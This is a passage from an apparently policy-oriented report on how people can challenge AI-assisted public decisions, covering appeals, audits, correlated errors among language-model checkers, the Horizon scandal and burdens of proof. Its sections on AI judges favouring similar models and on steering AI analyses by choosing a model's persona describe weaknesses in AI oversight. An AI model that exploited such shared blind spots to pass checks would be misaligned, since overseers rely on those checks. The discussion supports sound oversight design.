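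A successful property-tax appeal mostly moves the tax onto other people. Businesses won nearly 90% of all reductions by value, which shifted about $1.9 billion onto homeowners over three years. Appeals raised residential bills by 5.2% in the richest areas and 9.8% in the poorest. Unequal appeals by homeowners probably explain less than half of that difference, because homeowners' appeals reduced the total assessed value of homes by about 3.3% in the richest areas and 1.2% in the poorest, a gap of roughly two percentage points. Much of the rest probably depends on where businesses won their reductions.

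Liu found that appeals did not undo the gain in fairness from Chicago's new valuation model. Before the model, Chicago valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their price than expensive ones. The slope that measures this bias was −0.43 in 2020, where zero means no bias, and the new model moved it 0.216 towards zero. Appeals could have reversed this gain, because a home valued at about 2.7 times as much as another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an appeal, and the average appeal rate was 13%. But the improvement was still 0.216 when Liu recalculated it using the values left after both stages of appeal.

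The two results are compatible. Appeals by better-off owners and businesses did cost poorer owners money, but appeals by homeowners were too few and too small to cancel the effect of a better model. The model valued every home, while appeals covered only about one in eight each year. An agency that wants fair results should improve its first decisions as well as its appeals. The model reduced the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago but not in the suburbs.

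### Four ways to get more errors corrected

**Automatic review** most helps people who would never appeal. A second official rechecks every refusal without the applicant having to ask. In the earlier example, suppose the 5,000 wrong decisions were among 50,000 refusals. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 3,000 decisions, compared with 400 through appeals. But if the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 45,000 correct refusals, that creates 2,250 new errors. The agency would be left with 4,250 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the 4,600 that remain after appeals, although more of them would favour the applicant.

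A reviewer also sees only what is in the file. If Medicare appeals often succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, reviewing the original request again would not have the same effect. The reviewer would have to contact people and ask what is missing. For a general policy, the nearest equivalent is a regular independent check that happens whether or not anyone complains.

**Funded advocates** can find missing evidence and explain what a notice means, but they need a large enough budget. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. They also cite a report that some defenders in New Orleans had seven minutes per client, which is too little time to examine a DNA program. The budget must therefore cover experts, and advocates should be able to request money without revealing their case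 to the other side. One state changed its law to let defenders make these requests with no prosecutor present.

A challenge to the flood rule would cost 300,000 euros, which is 3% of what the rule should save in its first year. The water authority could pay this into a fund, but somebody else should decide who receives it, since the authority would have a motive to turn down the best critics. Downstream towns should be able to apply too, because they stand to lose if the valley wins, just as some property owners pay more when others win tax appeals.

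Group claims let people share the cost of a challenge, which can target a whole policy. They also make it harder for the government to protect a system by conceding individual cases. Several defense lawyers said that when they came close to a real test of the software, the prosecution withdrew the evidence or offered a better plea deal. This helped their client, but the next defendant faced the same software with no ruling on whether it worked.

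It seems to help a lot when people do not have to object individually. In Cook County, condominium associations often appeal property valuations on behalf of all their owners. Oakland and West Englewood are both poor, mostly Black areas of Chicago with median household incomes below 30,000 dollars, but in 2021 owners contested about 46% of valuations in Oakland and only 3.4% in West Englewood. Condominium appeals probably explain much of the difference, since they did well in Oakland.

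The valley's residents would find it harder to pay for a group claim. A lawyer who wins a tax appeal can take a share of the refund, but a better flood rule produces no refund to share. Verfassungsblog notes that groups bringing public-interest cases often depend on crowdfunding, and that critics question their claim to speak for the public. A residents' association could answer those critics by letting all 4,000 people vote on whether to sue and what to ask for.

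**AI tools that help people object** could find deadlines, explain notices in plain language and draft appeals. They seem most useful for simple cases. In Cook County, homeowners who filed for themselves won about 45% of their appeals, compared with 38% for those with a lawyer or tax representative. This suggests that many people can win with a clear form and the right facts. It doesn't show that representation hurts, because lawyers may take on weaker or more complicated cases.

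A bad tool can also cause someone to lose her case. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", after alleging that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Good tools may cause problems too, because businesses and wealthy owners can also use them, and a forum may receive more objections than it can read.

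AI might also take over some of the hydrologist's work. If it reduced the cost of challenging the flood rule from 300,000 euros to 30,000, a lone resident would still need 120 years to recover her money. The four cures deal with different obstacles:

| Cure | Where it helps most | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review | Individual errors that are visible in the file | Missing evidence and objections to the policy itself |
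| Funded advocates | People who lack expertise or fear acting alone | Secret or missing records, and overloaded offices |
| Group claims | Small losses shared by many people | Funding when victory brings no money |
| AI tools | Simple cases with clear rules and accessible records | Standing, secrecy and retaliation |

A publicly funded group claim looks like the best option for the valley. The authority should also send every household a letter with the damage figures under both rules, and the deadline for a challenge should run from the day it arrives. An AI tool could help residents answer the letter. Their hydrologist would still need access to the flood model, because without it the 300,000 euros would mostly pay for an expert to read the authority's own report.

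## Checking the AI's analysis independently

If the valley's hydrologist gets access to the flood model, she has to choose which checks to run, because each kind shows something different. Someone also has to check the model when nobody has objected, since a harmful policy may produce no complaints.

### Waiting for complaints or inspecting routinely

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it intervenes in response to complaints. A Congress that holds few inspections may therefore still be supervising its agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have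 good reason to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they spend much of their time on officials who have done nothing wrong, whereas a complaint points to something that bothers somebody.

This works only if somebody notices the harm. In Hall and Miler's (2008) summary, disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. That is plausible for a trade association that watches one regulator all year. It is much less plausible for people in the valley, who could go a decade without noticing that their flood risk had doubled. Other harms are even harder to notice. For example, someone whom a model never selects for a training course may not know the course exists.

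People can complain about harms they can see and trace to a decision, but routine inspections have to find the rest. If an independent check of the flood rule cost 300,000 euros every three years, it would use 1% of the 30 million euros that the rule should save in that time. Inspections and complaints also help each other, because residents can complain about the valley's new flood risk once an inspector publishes it, and the next inspector can use their complaints to decide where to look.

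An inspector and a challenger can use the same kinds of check:

| Check | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same data | The published figures come from this analysis | The data, the model and the aim |
| Use new data or a different model | The result does not depend on one flood record or one model | Anything the old and new versions share |
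| Give the question to many separate teams | The answer does not depend much on the analysts' choices | Mistakes that most of the teams make |
| Search deliberately for failures | The rule survived the attacks people tried | Failures nobody thought of |

### Running the same analysis again

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could not get even the simplest of these checks. Their school district rated them partly on a score that a private company calculated from their students' test results. The company treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, and the district did not verify the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that teachers who might lose their jobs over the scores had no meaningful way to make sure the scores were correct. The court let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected their argument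 that the scores were too poor a measure to be a rational basis for decisions. In the settlement that followed, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

The court let the company keep its secrets. It reasoned that when a public body's use of a secret algorithm for high-stakes decisions denies people a fair procedure, the proper remedy is to drop the policy rather than reveal the secrets. A water authority whose contractor refuses access to the flood model could face the same choice.

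The scores in Houston also depended on one another. The district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying for the whole analysis again, and that this might change everyone else's score. An individual right to correct mistakes does little to help in such a system unless somebody can re-run the whole analysis.

Re-running an analysis requires good records. Aler Tubella and colleagues want organisations to keep the inputs to a decision, the relevant circumstances at the time, and the version of the system that made it, because a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time of the hearing. If a language model did the analysis, the authority must also keep the code the model wrote. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the same instructions can lead to different analyses of the same data, so an authority that kept only its instructions may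 be unable to reproduce its result.

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London used an epidemic model to project about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the disease. Their report influenced the decision to lock down. When they later released a tidied version of the code, programmers complained that it could give different results from the same starting settings, and some critics wanted the government to disregard the model. Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, ran the released code himself and got results mostly within 5% of those in the report.

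Eglen re-ran the model and reproduced the figures, which critics had said nobody could do. This could not show whether the model described the epidemic well, because a model with a wrong assumption will give the same wrong results when it is run again.

Finding the mistakes in an analysis is much harder than reproducing its results. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science article, look for errors in its code or data, and propose two further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people passed everything to ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

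| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so (minutes) | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The organisers had already reproduced the selected results, so these percentages measure the teams' ability, not how many articles can be reproduced. The teams used models from 2024, which are much weaker than those of 2026, so the figure of 37% is probably out of date. The teams also missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers knew about, which is more worrying. The human-only teams did better than average, but the paper's estimates imply that even they missed nearly four in five. The teams had one day and no bonus for finding errors, so a paid audit should do better, but "we reproduced the results and found no errors"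 is still weaker evidence than it sounds.

Oddly, people with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors than people without it. The researchers suggest that teams with AI may have put in less effort because they shifted some responsibility to it. A forum that receives an AI-assisted check should therefore ask which parts a person examined.

### Changing the data or the model

Eglen's re-run of the Imperial model used the original settings, so it couldn't show how much the results depended on them. Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested this in a second study by varying the model's inputs. They found that 19 of the 940 input parameters had the most influence, and that uncertainty about those 19 grew by up to 300% in the results.

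The hydrologist could similarly test the flood rule on rainfall from a neighbouring basin, on floods that the system didn't use to design the rule, or in a model based on physical equations, since the authority's model learned from data. If the new rule still saves about ten million euros compared with the old one, the saving probably doesn't depend on chance features of the original record. If the new rule does worse than the old one, the authority's analysis may be wrong, or the neighbouring basin may simply be different, and somebody has to find out which.

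A second analysis doesn't test anything it shares with the first. For example, a new flood model that takes its damage figures from the authority's register will leave out the same houses as the old model. Before hiring anyone, a challenger should list what the two analyses will share, including data, software, rainfall assumptions and people.

### Giving the question to many teams

Analysts who study the same data separately often disagree. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of lighter-skinned players to nearly three times as high. The teams made different but defensible choices, for example about which features of a player to adjust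 for. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a later study in which 73 teams examined one question about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

These questions might have been unusually hard to settle. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) therefore took a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. According to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Analysts working on the same claim had the same data and question but could choose their own methods. Their conclusions could differ dramatically, and Aczel and colleagues recommend against simply assuming that a result from a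 single analysis is robust.

Most flood policies rest on a single analysis, because hiring thirty teams costs too much. AI agents could make it affordable to run many analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents separately tested six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market on the same trading data, and they disagreed about as much as human teams had. On the red-card question, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 86% of AI analyses reached a "yes", compared with 76% of human ones. The AI conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly.

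*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that when anyone can easily generate many defensible analyses, they can report only the ones they like. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that researchers could steer the results by choosing the AI model and its persona, even among methodologically sound analyses. An AI reviewer had judged 86% of the reports sound. The water authority could therefore choose an agent whose persona favors the result it wants, and the analysis could pass review without containing a false statement.

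The solution is to have someone other than the authority write the instructions before any results exist, and to publish every result. The residents would then see whether 28 of 30 analyses favour the new rule or only 16. If the results varied widely, as they did among the five flood models, the authority would have to justify its choice on other grounds. Similar results would show that the answer hardly depends on the analysts' choices, though all 30 analyses could still share a mistake.

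### Looking for the worst case

None of these checks measures how much damage the rule could do in bad conditions, so someone has to look for that deliberately. An engineer, perhaps with an AI system's help, could search for physically possible storms in which the rule does far worse than the old one, or test what happens when a river gauge breaks and reads too low.

A single failure of this kind is strong evidence, since anyone can feed the same storm into the model and see the rule fail. How much it matters depends on how often such a storm occurs. Suppose the storm would cause 200 million euros of extra damage. If it comes once in 10,000 years, it adds 20,000 euros to expected yearly damage, and the rule is still a good one. If it comes once in 100 years, it adds 2 million, raising expected yearly damage under the new rule from 40 to 42 million. The overlooked rule that spares the valley,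 at 41 million, would then be better, provided it doesn't fail in the same storm.

A search that finds no faults is harder to interpret than one that does, because it may have been too short or the searchers may not have wanted to find any. The searchers should report what they tried and for how long. It also helps if they would gain from finding a fault, like a hydrologist working for the valley or an engineer who receives a bonus for each serious fault. Some researchers would have two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, so that each has an incentive to find faults in the other's argument.

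### Results that a machine can check

People can safely accept some results without anyone understanding how an AI system reached them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If the system writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, even if the proof runs to thousands of pages that nobody has read. People only have to trust the small checking program, which is the same for every proof, and read the statement of the theorem to make sure the system proved what they wanted.

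Some public decisions can be checked in this way. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organisations translate their legal duties into exact conditions, which a program can apply to any contested decision. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised some fares by up to 30% after the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt. One condition might be that cheap seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. A program can check this against the sales records, regardless of how the pricing algorithm works. The researchers expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world.

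The water authority could use it for a condition such as "no gate opens by more than one metre an hour", because a log records the gates' movements. The authority could not use it for a limit of 500,000 euros on the extra damage in any one community, which looks just as precise, because expected damage comes from a forecast and no log contains it.

A machine can also check an alternative more easily than it can find one. If the residents' hydrologist produced a rule that spares the valley, the authority could run it in its own model that afternoon and see whether total damage is 41 million. But the test would show only how the rule performs in the model.

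People can rarely check forecasts of a policy's effects mechanically, however carefully the forecasts are written down. The claim that the new rule saves ten million euros a year compares the basin's future with the rule to its future without it, and only one of these will happen. Checking is even harder when the events are rare. Suppose people in the valley wanted to use floods alone to tell whether the yearly risk was still 5% or had risen to 10%. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need roughly 150 years of records from an unchanging climate.

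The authority can still test parts of the forecast much sooner. The flood model predicts how high the river will rise at each gauge when the gates open by a given amount, and the authority can compare that with the actual level every time it rains. The authority should publish these predictions in advance. If they turn out wrong, it shouldn't put much trust in the model's forecasts of rare floods, but even a model that passes this test may still fail in a storm bigger than any in its data.

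### What a shared blind spot costs

A second opinion is useful to the extent that the second person makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 analyses are wrong. If the checker misses 20% of the errors, 20 wrong analyses pass. If the checker shares the analysts' blind spots and misses 70%, 70 pass. Brodeur's teams missed 85% on average, and at that rate 85 would pass.

Accuracy figures show little of this difference. The first checker gives the right verdict on 98% of all analyses and the one with shared blind spots does so on 93%, so a contractor could advertise either as highly accurate. A forum should instead ask what share of the real errors the checker catches.

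Adding more checkers has the same problem. If a second checker misses 20% of the 20 wrong analyses that the first let through, four remain. If the second thinks much like the first and misses 70% of them, 14 remain.

### AI systems that make the same mistakes

An authority that wants a cheap second opinion will probably ask another AI system, and it might assume that a model from a different company is independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. An authority that treated agreement between two models as confirmation would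 accept these shared mistakes.

Buying from a different company helps only a little. In the larger collection, a shared developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points and a shared architecture by about eight, other things being equal. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although their names don't suggest a connection and the researchers knew of no public statement that they were related.

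Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. In its simplest form, the measure takes the agreement above this level as a share of the most there could be:

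κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between unrelated mistakes and identical ones. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

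They also asked AI models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a version of the test with known answers (51% to 41%).

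More judges do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges k and the average correlation φ between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

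With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for any panel whose members' errors are equally and positively correlated. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

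The questions came from a dataset on which people often disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimated their effective number of votes on the same questions at 5.8.

Models also share errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The task in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer to policy analysis because the models had to estimate quantities. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

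AI analysts were found to disagree as much as human teams, but they can still share a bias. The estimation study found that repeated answers from one model scatter independently around that model's average, while different models' averages tend to be wrong in the same direction. Thirty AI analyses of the flood rule could likewise estimate savings anywhere from 6 to 14 million euros, which would look like a healthy range of opinion even if the true figure was 3 million.

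Nobody has measured how often one AI system misses another's errors in a flood analysis, so the 70% above is only an illustration. Most of these studies use short questions with known answers, and the 2025 papers tested models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the trend both papers found gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be less alike.

Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a vote discards the right answer when only one model gives it. A checker could instead ask a person to look at the evidence after every serious dissent. For the flood rule, that person should also consult sources the models do not share, such as measurements from the river, a survey of the valley's houses, or a model built on physical equations.

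### How many clean cases are enough

Inspectors cannot look at everything, so they take a sample and often find no errors in it. How much this proves depends on the size of the sample. If 1% of an agency's decisions were wrong, each randomly chosen decision would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of finding no error among n of them would be 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

| Cases checked, all clean | Chance of this if 1% of decisions are wrong |
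|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 299 | 4.95% |

An inspector who wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence must therefore check 299 cases and find no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 298 cases would still be just above 5%. For an error rate of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives approximately the number of cases needed. If the inspector does find one error, the sample must grow to 473 with no second error to support the same claim.

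This assumes that the inspector recognises every error. An inspector who misses 20% of errors would see them in only 0.8% of cases and would need 373 clean cases. One who misses 70% would need 998. If the inspector tends to miss the kinds of errors a system makes, a small sample can look clean even when the system makes many of them.

The cases must also be a random sample, so the arithmetic does not apply if the agency picks them or if they all come from people who appealed. The result also reflects only how common errors are, not how serious they are. An agency could pass with a 0.5% error rate even if every error caused someone to lose their home.

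A general policy may not produce enough cases to sample. The basin has one flood rule and perhaps one serious flood in several years, so observing 299 floods without an error would take many centuries. Sampling can still test some of the evidence behind the rule. An inspector could pick 299 houses in the valley at random and check whether the authority's register lists each one at the right value. Someone could also run the rule on 299 random storms, but the storms would come from a simulator, and the sample wouldn't test whether the simulator was right.

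### Who checks the checkers, and who pays

The simplest way to measure how many errors a checker misses is to plant some. Brodeur and colleagues could work out how much their teams missed because the organisers already knew about mistakes in some of the articles. A regulator could test prospective auditors of public AI systems in a similar way, by mixing analyses that contain planted errors with genuine ones. An auditor who caught 16 of 20 planted errors would have missed 20%, but the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the regulator should keep planting errors each year and publish the cumulative results.

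Whoever checks the regulator may also need checking, but in practice publication can end this chain. If the data, the code and the checker's report are public, a rival hydrologist or a university can find a mistake without being appointed to look for one. Where the data must stay private, the regulator could give access to several outsiders who are independent of one another.

A checker who depends on the authority for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, so it matters who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were above it. In an experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.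 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a flood model, and repeating measurements would not settle every dispute about a model.

American laws on AI auditors have not gone as far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. New York City has a stricter law on software that helps employers choose staff. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor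 must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races but does not test whether it picks good workers.

Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers in the city and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, a decision the law largely leaves to them. An audit requirement therefore needs a public list of the systems it covers, so that people can see which audits are missing.

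Neither law would help the valley, since a flood rule is neither an advanced AI model nor a hiring tool. The basin could copy the arrangement from Gujarat. The independently run fund for challengers could also pay for routine checks. Whoever runs the fund would draw each checker at random from a list of qualified people. The checker would receive the same fee whatever the report said, and someone else would occasionally repeat the work. The checker should also get the residents' list of suspicions before starting, because residents may know about things nobody thought to put in the model, such as a culvert blocked since 2019.

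## Who hears the challenge and how they decide

The valley's hydrologist can write an excellent report on the flood rule and still lose if the tribunal presumes that the authority's model is right and asks only whether a sensible authority could have relied on it. Few reports will be good enough to pass that test. But if the tribunal makes the authority prove every figure from scratch, the authority may never be able to change a rule again.

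### Independence from the agency and the AI supplier

An office inside the water authority would be the quickest forum. Its staff know the files, can run the model, and could add a missing house to the register within a week, so internal review makes sense for small mistakes. But Pettit requires a forum independent of whoever made the decision, and a junior reviewer couldn't change the authority's policy. Residents who object to the rule itself should be able to go straight to an outside body, since people drop out at every extra stage.

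Independence from the AI supplier is easier to overlook. A tribunal might have no ties to the authority and still rent its document-search software from the company that built the flood system, or take advice from an engineer who hopes to work there. It could also use a second AI system to check the first, although systems from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. The tribunal should publish which software it uses and who has paid its advisers. A very strict rule on advisers would exclude too many of the few people who understand these systems, because many of them have worked for a supplier. Excluding only those with recent or expected income from the system's supplier seems a reasonable compromise.

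### How courts came to trust the Horizon system

The best-known case of a forum failing to test a computer's output comes from the UK. In 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, which subpostmasters run. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

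Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section was useless and proposed that courts presume machines were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change. Mason recounts in *Evidence from computers* that the Commission did not think the presumption would be too hard on defendants. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* traces the mistake to a belief that operators cause most computer errors or can see them.

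At trial, the prosecution would produce Horizon's record of the shortfall, and the court would presume that the record was right. A subpostmaster who blamed the computer then needed evidence of a fault. She could not see the bugs from her branch, and the Post Office did not disclose the ones it knew about. The law allowed her to rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* describes the task as usually insurmountable.

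It took a group claim, *Bates v Post Office* (2019), to get the system itself examined. The High Court found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls. Courts began to overturn convictions in 2021, and in 2024 an act of Parliament quashed most of the rest.

A presumption like this can badly mislead courts even when a system is very reliable. If 10,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and the software invents a shortfall in one set out of every 10,000, there will be 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 12, half of all the shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.99% of the time. Software errors are much more common in court cases than in the software's output as a whole, because courts see the cases in which it reported something unusual.

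The courts also heard the cases one at a time, so no single trial was about why convictions had risen from about 8 a year to more than 50. That rise should have made somebody ask whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new software was at fault. A forum that hears challenges to an AI system should therefore keep a register of those challenges and look for patterns.

The presumption was only part of the problem, since no rule of evidence can stop a party from hiding documents. But section 69 would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon worked, so staying silent about the bugs would not have been enough.

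An independent commission has referred convictions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office program, to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing the appeals. Its chairman says that the evidence in these cases did not all come from Capture and that the Post Office must either concede an appeal or oppose it. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the board that advises on compensation sees a blatant conflict of interest and suggests that the court could arrange independent help instead. A tribunal on the flood rule could likewise have someone other than the authority or its contractor explain the model.

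### Who has to prove that the system works

Reform of the British presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed that April. The Expert Witness Institute reported that the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records.

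In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have removed the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and said this would leave the presumption in place.

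Procedure rules may not be able to change the presumption that computers work correctly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, a much smaller change than a new burden of proof. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, and it appears to remain in force as of October 2026.

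The main argument for the presumption is expedience. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from the professional body for legal executives, describes this as a core reason for the presumption and raises concerns about having to prove every system at every trial. The Lords amendment largely met this concern by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister showing that France, Germany and India have stricter rules, and their criminal courts still function.

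A proposed US federal rule, number 707, would put the burden of proof on a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), that party would have to show that the output is more likely than not to be reliable, for example through validation studies with a low error rate. NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, objected that the rule would encourage prosecutors to save money by doing without experts. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and to study it further. Utah's own rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

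In a civil case where both sides have good evidence, the burden of proof decides the outcome only if the tribunal finds both sides' claims equally likely. If it thinks there is a 45% chance that the flood rule reduces total damage, the authority loses whether it must prove that the rule works or the residents must prove that it does not. But if nobody has been able to test the model, the tribunal has nothing to base a percentage on, and whoever has to produce the evidence loses, as the subpostmasters did.

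The residents should have to give a specific reason for doubt, such as missing houses or an equally accurate model that gives the opposite result. The authority should then have to prove that its analysis is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the model, without making that side answer vague suspicions. The arrangement still depends on early access to the evidence. Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords debate how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Shifting the burden answers her question only if a modest doubt is enough to shift it.

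Downstream towns can fairly object that if the authority cannot prove its case, the basin keeps the old rule, which nobody has proved either and which may cost ten million euros a year more. So the authority should have to show that the new rule is probably better than the alternatives, including the old one, but not that it is certain to work.

### Deciding afresh or checking for reasonableness

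A forum that decides afresh takes the authority's place and works out the right decision, while a forum that reviews for reasonableness considers only whether a reasonable authority could have made the decision being challenged. Policies are very hard to challenge successfully under reasonableness review.

A March 2026 High Court case about electronic visas shows how hard it can be to win such a challenge. The UK Home Office had replaced millions of immigration documents with an online record and refused to issue any backup. Faults in the system kept one person from claiming benefits for six months and another for nine. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* reports that both the judge and the Home Office accepted that such people faced real difficulties. The court still upheld the policy, because the minister could rationally decide to refuse a backup.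 It regarded the balance between the general benefit of a digital system and the hardship to individuals as mainly a political judgement. The valley's residents would probably get a similar answer.

Courts have two good reasons for this restraint. Voters can replace ministers but not judges, and agencies usually know more about their subject than courts do. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

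The argument from expertise is weaker when the agency cannot follow its own analysis. A court that defers to hydrologists relies on their understanding of the river. If an AI system produced the flood rule and the hydrologists know only that it did well on past floods, they have much less understanding for the court to rely on, and an independent expert with access to the model could know as much as they do. The argument from democracy survives, but it covers choices of value and not questions of fact. The standard of review could therefore depend on the question:

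| Question | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the register list the valley's houses correctly? | Afresh | Evidence can settle it |
| Does the rule save what the authority claims? | Afresh, with independent expert help | The authority may understand the model no better than an outsider |
| Does the rule break a legal limit on harm? | Afresh | Interpreting the law is a court's job |
| How much should damage in the valley count? | Reasonableness, with published reasons | Officials who answer to voters should make political choices |

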